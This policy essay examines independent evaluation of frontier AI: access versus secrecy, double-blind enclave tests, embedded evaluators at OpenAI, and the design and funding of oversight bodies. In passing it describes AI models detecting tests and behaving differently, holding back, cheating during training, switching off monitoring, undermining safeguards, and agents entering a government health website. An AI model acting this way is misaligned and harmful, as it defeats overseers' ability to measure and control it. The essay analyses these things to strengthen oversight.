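Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets, but evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict with sets. The model's owner, *m*, and the evaluator, *e*, each have information they want to hide from the other (*P*ₘ and *P*ₑ) and require information from the other (*R*ₘ and *R*ₑ). A privacy problem arises if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ is not empty) or the owner requires something the evaluator wants to hide (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual.

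Suppose a developer wants to hide its model's weights and training data, and an evaluator requires the weights and the version number. They conflict over the weights. There is also a conflict in the other direction, because the evaluator wants to hide its test questions. The developer may have no interest in the questions, but it asks to watch the queries to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, and the queries contain the questions.

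The sets also suggest that evaluators and developers can resolve the problem by requiring less of each other. An evaluator can accept an arbitrary version number instead of technical details. A developer worried about an evaluator's security can accept an independent inspection instead of watching every query.

Leaked test questions can raise a score considerably. If a model can answer 60% of unseen questions but has memorised 20 of the 100 on the test, it will score about 68%. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved all 10 older programming problems and none of 10 recent ones. The risk of a leak is greater than in a school exam because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the model owner's computers. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous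 in themselves.

A developer that knows the test method can prepare for it even without seeing the questions. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer usually wouldn't need to detect a test, because evaluators tell it when they are testing.

Truong and colleagues propose making secret tests easier to trust by publishing what each test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, while keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works this way. But secrecy keeps developers from helping with a test. After METR's predecessor audited one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known their approach.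 Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might still have to rediscover some things the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

### Intermediaries, hashes and secure hardware

One remedy is a third party that both sides trust. It takes the model from the developer and the questions from the evaluator, runs the test, reports the result and deletes everything. A shared evaluation body could do this for all its members. But it would then hold valuable secrets from several companies, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need enough computing power to run the largest models, unless it worked inside the developers' own data centres. Developers would have to give up some control over the test, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult.

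An evaluator can protect the answers to a test by hashing them, which turns each answer into a short code that nobody can practically turn back into text. The evaluator publishes each question with its hashed answer, and the developer checks whether its model's answer produces the same code. The developer keeps the model's weights, and nobody can read a dangerous answer from the code. But the developer sees the questions, and hashing protects only answers that are hard to guess. Anyone can hash all four options of a multiple-choice question. If the answer is a five-digit number and each attempt takes one second, trying all 100,000 possibilities takes about 28 hours. Hashing also requires an exact match, so it can't grade an essay. Outsiders still have to trust the score the developer reports.

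Secure computation can protect both sides at once. In the standard example, two millionaires find out who is richer without telling each other how much they have. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, do something similar with an enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory:

1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip signs a hash of the software running on it. Both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
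2. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each also uploads its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
3. A program checks that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
4. When both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have chosen.

Google tried this in the summer of 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops AI audits, used questions from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with UK AISI and Anthropic, but it used an old public model and public data, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

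In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google states that it could not see the evaluators' prompts and that they could not see the model's weights. The arrangement still required some trust in Google, which supplied the model and the cloud computers, and whose own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code was too hard to adapt for the automatic check, so AVERI accepted it without a full inspection. The evaluators were much better protected than if they had relied on a promise not to keep logs, especially against accidental leaks. They were less well protected against deliberate cheating than the design intends.

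The test needed little extra computation, under 5% according to earlier measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The test ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. The method suits a fixed list of questions better than red teaming, where experts choose what to try next after reading each answer.

The same technology can help readers who weren't involved in the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the chip's signature to prove which test ran. The signature would make it harder for a developer to swap the model or the questions, but it can't show that the questions were good.

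### How much access each purpose needs

An evaluation body may need only the public product to reveal a danger. To show that a model is safe, it has to rule out other explanations for a good result. The model might have refused the task, held back, or behaved differently because it detected the test, or the problem might lie in an internal version that the evaluator never saw. Ruling out each explanation requires a different level of access.

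The body must also be free to publish its findings and to say what it was unable to see. In Milgrom's model of the salesman, buyers become suspicious only if they notice that something is missing. Evaluators can help readers notice by reporting that they asked for monitoring records and did not get them. If evaluators could not report this, readers would struggle to tell a report based on ten records from one based on a thousand.

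Exchange can work with less access. A developer that learns of a flaw can reproduce it on its own systems, so the evaluator doesn't have to see everything or persuade the public. Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to cooperate. Google's double-blind test was an exchange. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, as MINT Research notes. The public learned that the method works but not whether the model is safe.

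Deep access under strict confidentiality can still make people safer. After the monitoring review in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. If the fixes work, people benefit from them without reading the report. But they have to trust OpenAI that the fixes work, and a revealing body should make that trust unnecessary.

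### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and use its internal systems. In September 2026, leaders of frontier developers called for them as a first step towards slowing AI development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

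- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or pays them according to what they find.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may report where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety.
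- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators don't risk a lawsuit or the loss of their funding because of an unflattering finding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees who do similar risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is an exception.

These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic's plan to use evaluators from Accenture would probably fail the independence requirement, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The permitted grounds for redaction are also broad. Almost any detail of how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property, so how much companies can redact depends heavily on who settles disputes.

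### What OpenAI agreed to show

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
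| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, using Goodfire's software |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce is working on site for six weeks. Both have deeper access than METR had in June, when it could query GPT-5.6 Sol but not examine how OpenAI had trained it.

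Evaluators' rights to publish vary. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

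Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's entire post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the summer's monitoring reviewers had no comparable right to explain redactions.

Apollo can publish a claim an OpenAI employee makes in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from the system's records. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that may exist only in an employee's memory.

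The agreements give assessors less access than employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's and Transluce's published terms support the article's point about access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' messages on Slack. She said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

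OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. These are good reasons to begin with a pilot and to keep some systems closed to evaluators, but not to let the company choose whom an evaluator interviews about safety.

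A narrow scope is less of a problem if the conclusions are equally narrow. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, so it may be able to say a lot about that run. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so even four excellent reports would leave the public without an independent answer on that.

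### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure evaluators' new access to companies' operations produces useful results. Evaluators with access can still miss problems. Suppose a training run leaves 100 batches of transcripts, and 5 of them contain cheating. An evaluator who reads 10 batches at random has a 42% chance of seeing any of the 5, and would have to read 45 to raise the chance to 95%. If the developer picks the batches, even 45 without cheating are weak evidence that the rest are clean.

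Evaluators may also have more material than they can read. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong. More records would not have helped the reviewers much without more time or better tools.

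Apollo proposes to start from a specific claim by the developer and try to prove it wrong. "Our models are safe" is too vague to test this way. At OpenAI, one claim Apollo will examine is that models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. An evaluator can work out what evidence would contradict that claim, ask for it, and report whether the developer provided it. The claim then determines what access the evaluator needs. If the developer decides on the access first, the evaluator can only examine claims that can be tested with that access.

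### Bargaining over access

Governments also compete over who sees a model first. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

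On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the British institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company had commented when the two reports appeared. In November UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which supports the Telegraph's report.

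The US government had some reason to want to test models first, because fewer people can leak the details of a model's dangerous new ability when only one government knows them. But the British institute often finds flaws that developers then fix, and those fixes benefit American users too. The institute can still test a model as a customer once it is on sale, but that is too late to warn anyone before the release.

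The dispute also showed how weak the institute's position was. UK AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which the American government could interrupt with a request. Britain's best protection is to be useful to developers, because that gives them a reason to keep cooperating. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, credits the company's work with the two institutes with improvements in security. But the need to be useful encourages an institute to concentrate on findings that help the developer and to be careful with those that embarrass it.

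Private evaluators face similar pressure. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access. OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors, and their terms differ. A developer that negotiates with evaluators separately can favour those who ask for the least.

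A shared body could negotiate one set of minimum terms for all its evaluators and publish any refusal. A developer that refused the terms would lose every evaluator in the group, not just the most demanding one. A legal right of access would be stronger, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written right could shift the imbalance of power in evaluators' favour and leave models much less secure.

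## What the body should be empowered to do

Better access would let evaluators find more, but someone must still decide how to act on the findings. If testers discover that a new model can break into most small companies' networks, a shared body whose only task is to measure would report the result and leave the decision to others. A body with wider powers could also set a limit on hacking ability, approve the auditors who test for it, certify models that stay below the limit, or block the release of models that exceed it. These tasks need different laws, budgets and staff, and taking on one may make the body worse at another.

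### Five tasks

| Task | Law | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what models can do | None while developers cooperate; a right of access if they refuse | High, because every new model needs new tests | Researchers skilled in elicitation, experts in fields such as biology and hacking |
| Setting standards for tests and reports | None if the standards are voluntary; a law that refers to them if they are to bind anyone | Low | Specialists in measurement, people who can broker agreement |
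| Approving auditors | None for a voluntary mark; a licensing law if developers may use only approved auditors | Moderate | Inspectors who can judge other people's tests |
| Certifying models | A rule that makes the certificate matter, and some protection from lawsuits | High, because every new version needs a new decision | Evaluators, and senior people who will answer for a verdict |
| Enforcing rules | Legal powers to demand information, fine companies and stop sales, with a right of appeal | Moderate, but high when a company goes to court | Investigators and lawyers |

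Existing budgets give a rough idea of the differences. The British institute, which mainly measures, has more than 20 times as much money as the Frontier Model Forum, which writes guidance and runs an exchange.

Standards are easy to write but need constant revision. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that standards for tests should secure. A result should be true of the test itself, hold outside the test, and come out the same when somebody repeats the test, and other institutions should be able to run the test on their own computers. Many tests fall short, since rephrasing a question can change a model's score substantially. But Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes quickly, so they propose a standing group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

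A body that approves auditors has to judge their skill, methods and conflicts of interest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that each approval should cover only a defined kind of work. An auditor qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess hacking. They also think the approving body should not do evaluations itself, because it would then compete with the auditors it inspects.

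Certification would require a large testing staff. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so three developers would submit about 18 models a year. If testing each model took a team 20 business days, 18 models would take 360, more than one team can work in a year. Each type of risk also needs its own specialists.

Certifiers would also have to promise more than the science supports, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute.

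The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* objects to measurement without certification. It argues that evaluators let companies continue until a third party proves that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. It also quotes the British institute's statement that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of safety. Compulsory certification would shift the burden to developers. But if no test can prove a frontier model safe, a certifier would have to either refuse every model or give false assurance. People who think that frontier AI could cause human extinction may welcome a general refusal. For anyone who wants some models on the market, a narrow certificate is more useful, such as one stating that a specified version resisted a specified set of attacks.

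Enforcement depends most on law. Developers could agree by contract to pay penalties to a private body, but they could leave when the contract ended, and a developer that never signed would owe nothing.

### Candour and punishment

Critics of giving one body every power argue that it can't both receive confidential reports and punish the companies that make them. Developers will be candid only if they are promised that nobody will use their findings against them, but an enforcer's job is to use such findings. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can switch off the company's own monitoring. If the developer tells a shared body, it gets help worth 10 and loses 4 in staff time and commercial advantage, a net gain of 6. If the body can also impose fines, and three in ten such reports lead to a fine of 30, the expected fine is 9, so reporting leaves the developer worse off by 3. It will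 keep quiet unless silence would hurt it too.

Developers might, however, be penalised for hiding a flaw. If that penalty is 60 and testers uncover one hidden flaw in five, hiding a flaw costs 12 on average, while reporting it costs only 3. The developer then does better to report, even to a body that may fine it, and this holds as long as testers uncover more than one hidden flaw in twenty. A body can therefore punish developers and still receive candid reports where outsiders have a fair chance of discovering what a company hides. Outsiders often lack that chance with unreleased models, and a developer can escape both penalties by never looking for the flaw.

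Supporters of stronger powers reply that exchange without consequences changes nothing, because a developer can accept a warning and release the model anyway. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tested something close to this claim. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable developer's models. The paper classed 179 of these as significant risks and looked for a public response from the developer.

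The researchers found no specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments did little more. Of the 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company publicly describes a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and credits the outside finding. A company that quietly repairs a flaw counts as not having responded, so the 14% response rate is a minimum. If companies had quietly acted on half of the other 154 findings, the true rate would be 57%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies lack accountability than that they fail to act. The findings were also public, and companies may respond differently to confidential warnings from rivals.

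The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A shared body would need little power to carry out some of these procedures. For example, it could require each member to respond to a serious finding in writing within 30 days, and it could publish the number of overdue responses. This would put pressure on developers without using their reports as evidence to fine them.

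### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The American nuclear industry has had a confidential exchange alongside a public enforcer since 1979. After the accident at Three Mile Island that year, the companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the industry pays for all of its work. INPO evaluates each plant and scores it from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). It keeps the results from the public, and it usually leaves out the plant's name when it passes lessons on to other operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the same plants and can fine their owners or order the plants to shut down.

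The two organisations cooperate but don't share everything. NRC and INPO's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) covers the exchange of experience and data on safety and security, but leaves the NRC legally responsible for regulation. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 1991 that earlier agreements let the NRC review INPO's work but were not legally binding, and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports. In reply to a records request, NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to the operating experience reports on INPO's private network. In response to a 2008 request for the same records, the agency withheld all those it could find.

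This history supports keeping information exchange separate from punishment. An operator can be frank with INPO partly because what it says won't routinely reach the regulator. The NRC can manage without INPO's files because it has its own inspectors and the legal power to demand evidence. The arrangement has also lasted, with INPO helping write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States prepared for review by other countries.

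But INPO's influence has depended partly on the regulator. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did not change enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's criticism had far more influence once the plant was closed, and the company's top managers left the following year. Confidential advice alone had not been enough, as supporters of stronger powers would expect. Still, INPO did not need the power to close a plant, because the NRC had it.

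The confidentiality that allowed this candour also kept the public uninformed. Critics of the Nine Mile Point plant in New York asked the NRC to obtain and publish INPO's reports on it, arguing that INPO was doing the regulator's work in secret. Their criticism was fair wherever the regulator relied on INPO instead of doing its own inspections.

AI developers would find it harder to copy this model. Most American utilities in the 1980s sold power in separate regions, so a utility in Georgia lost few customers by helping one in Ohio, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Reactor operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may worry less about this when a rival's failure brings them customers. Most importantly, no American agency has powers over AI models like the NRC's over reactors, so a confidential body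 for AI developers would have no enforcer working alongside it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulator without government oversight. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with US government backing, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms.

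FINRA is a private organisation, but its powers rest on law. Under the Securities Exchange Act, firms that trade securities for the public generally have to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm usually has to stop dealing with the public. A broker therefore can't escape a fine by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, so the largest brokers can't write whatever rules they like.

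The planned Standards Authority has neither this compulsion nor this supervision. A draft executive order on a public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, 李 reports. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went further. By late September they had not set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and penalties that rivals imposed on one another might break competition law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that early design choices would decide whether a body on FINRA's model worked. Without legal backing, the companies' body would be structured like FINRA but lack the source of its authority.

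The investor site Stocktwits lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how developers should carry out their voluntary safety commitments
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The plan therefore covers standards and the approval of auditors. Both are useful even if the body has no legal powers. For example, a common form for incident reports helps anyone who chooses to use it.

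Members of the working group disagree about whether the body should also run tests. Some want it to because they think the American government's testing centre lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and the centre's small budget supports this view. But testing would make the Standards Authority much more expensive, and most of the money would come from the companies whose models it tested. The Standards Authority would also compete with the auditors it approved. If an auditor missed a serious flaw that the Standards Authority's own testers had also missed, the Standards Authority would find it awkward to criticise that auditor. Paying independent evaluators to run more tests would address the shortfall with less conflict of interest.

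The choice of scientific advisers raises a similar difficulty. The candidates reportedly include Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, and few people know more about evaluation. But Barnes runs METR and could help set the qualifications for auditors like it. Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre, also sits on the board of the foundation of OpenAI, one of the companies under review.

It is also unsettled whose models would be covered. The organisers don't expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part in the first round of evaluations, 李 reports, but the rules could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. The Standards Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models need testing, so three companies could determine when a competitor's product needs a costly review. Setting the threshold low would burden small developers, but raising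 it too far would leave capable open models untested. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat.

Stan reports that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have criticised industry self-regulation. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large laboratories of forming a cartel, agrees that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect. Giving other developers and independent members real votes would answer part of this criticism, but only a government could give the body the power FINRA has over firms that want to leave.

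The Information reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December there was no confirmed report that they had done so.

### Promises and legal powers

The White House Accord of September 2026 also relies on companies' promises. NPR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss deadlines. A White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditor. By then, each company must also announce a timetable for technical controls to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Minimum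 standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Outside auditors could check developers' safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders have no reliable way to judge these claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The Accord's deadlines will make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how good that auditor is.

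Governments elsewhere have chosen legal duties:

| | White House Accord | EU AI Office | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Each company hires an auditor | The Office can evaluate models or appoint experts to do it | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Penalty for refusing | None in law | Fines | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |
| Position in December 2026 | Signed, first deadlines approaching | Powers in law | Announced, no draft law published |

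The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to reduce a risk or remove the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules.

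The AI Office also belongs to the International Network, so it exchanges information with some governments and can also punish companies. Combining these roles has done little harm because the Network's members ran their joint exercises on models that were already available, and mostly learned about methods. The conflict between the roles would become serious if another member gave the AI Office test results for an unreleased model. Developers that give the British institute early access could fear a European fine, and might refuse access unless the institute promised not to share the results with the AI Office.

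On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a plan to regulate frontier AI companies. The same day, it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or an incident.

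An Australian parliamentary committee also recommended "limited use protections", which would restrict how enforcers use certain information that a company volunteers. In the earlier example, such a rule would remove the expected fine of 9 for reporting a flaw but keep the penalty of 60 for hiding one. Reporting would again bring a gain of 6, while silence would still bring an average loss of 12. Legislators would have to prevent companies from reporting a problem merely to gain immunity. They could protect the report itself but let the regulator act on evidence it finds independently. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

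Australia's proposed split between regulator and institute may resemble the nuclear model only superficially. If the institute's testers advise the regulator on individual cases, developers will treat them as inspectors. To keep developers' trust, the institute would need clear rules about which findings it can pass on.

American states have also moved towards legal duties. According to the lawyer Tam in *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but does not specify who approves them. If developers can choose their own auditors, this could set off the race to the bottom among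 evaluators that Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2023. A California law of September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't oblige any developer to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would close both gaps by requiring the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by federally licensed evaluators.

### Separating the tasks

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for dividing these powers. They would let independent verification organisations evaluate AI systems and leave nearly everything else to other bodies, under four principles:

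- **Findings are evidence, not verdicts.** Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
- **Those who set rules don't apply them.** Legislators decide which systems need evaluation, standards bodies define good practice, and neither runs the tests.
- **Those who apply rules don't police themselves.** A separate oversight body approves evaluators, inspects their work and can withdraw approval.
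- **Those who pay don't control the evaluation.** Companies fund it but can't choose the evaluator or suppress the result.

If a school wanted to use an AI tutor built on a frontier model, a selection committee would assign an evaluator with experience of both AI and education. The evaluator would record its plan before testing, including the evidence it needed, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute over access. If the developer still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass by denying access. The public would receive a statement of the result and its limits. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something.

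This plan would make findings more consequential, but companies would have to treat the evaluators as inspectors, since a regulator might read the full report. Rivals would need somewhere else to exchange early warnings. The plan also requires several institutions that don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators, many of whom share professional and social circles with developers' staff. If the same small group of people writes the standards, inspects the auditors and performs the audits, separating the organisations will provide less independence than the plan suggests.

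Kalkar and colleagues also object that most laws and proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses too, such as software that screens job applicants. A shared body that examined every such use would have little time left for frontier models, so it would do better to write common methods and leave individual products to specialist evaluators.

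### Who pays the evaluators

Developers still run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them. The data include only what developers and funders disclose, so some outside tests and financial ties may be missing.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from each of four developers would lose a quarter of its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. If the fund assigns the work instead, an angry developer can't take its business elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital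 spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six such companies would provide between $60 million and $300 million a year. The British institute's budget is about $80 million, so even $60 million would pay for a lot of testing.

They wanted the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the first members and provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit to run the fund. They would also rotate evaluators that work with a single company, and protect those who report interference. Because contributions would be voluntary at first, developers could together stop paying if they disliked the fund's work, even though no company could punish one evaluator for one report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an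 irrevocable trust for the board, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it still relies on Meta to add more.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory fee. Their precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American companies' accounts. The law obliges companies to pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. For AI, evaluators would submit plans to a committee on which neither companies nor evaluators could vote. The committee would check technical quality before comparing prices, and the fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't request a more lenient one. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and investigations after incidents.

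The fund would be part of the body that approves evaluators, but managed separately. This could give one institution considerable power, since an evaluator that had a dispute with its inspectors might also lose its assignments. Complete separation would be safer but more expensive. The companies could start a voluntary fund within months, whereas a compulsory one needs legislation. If they start a voluntary fund, they should commit several years of money in advance so that they can't respond to an unwelcome report by cutting the next year's budget.
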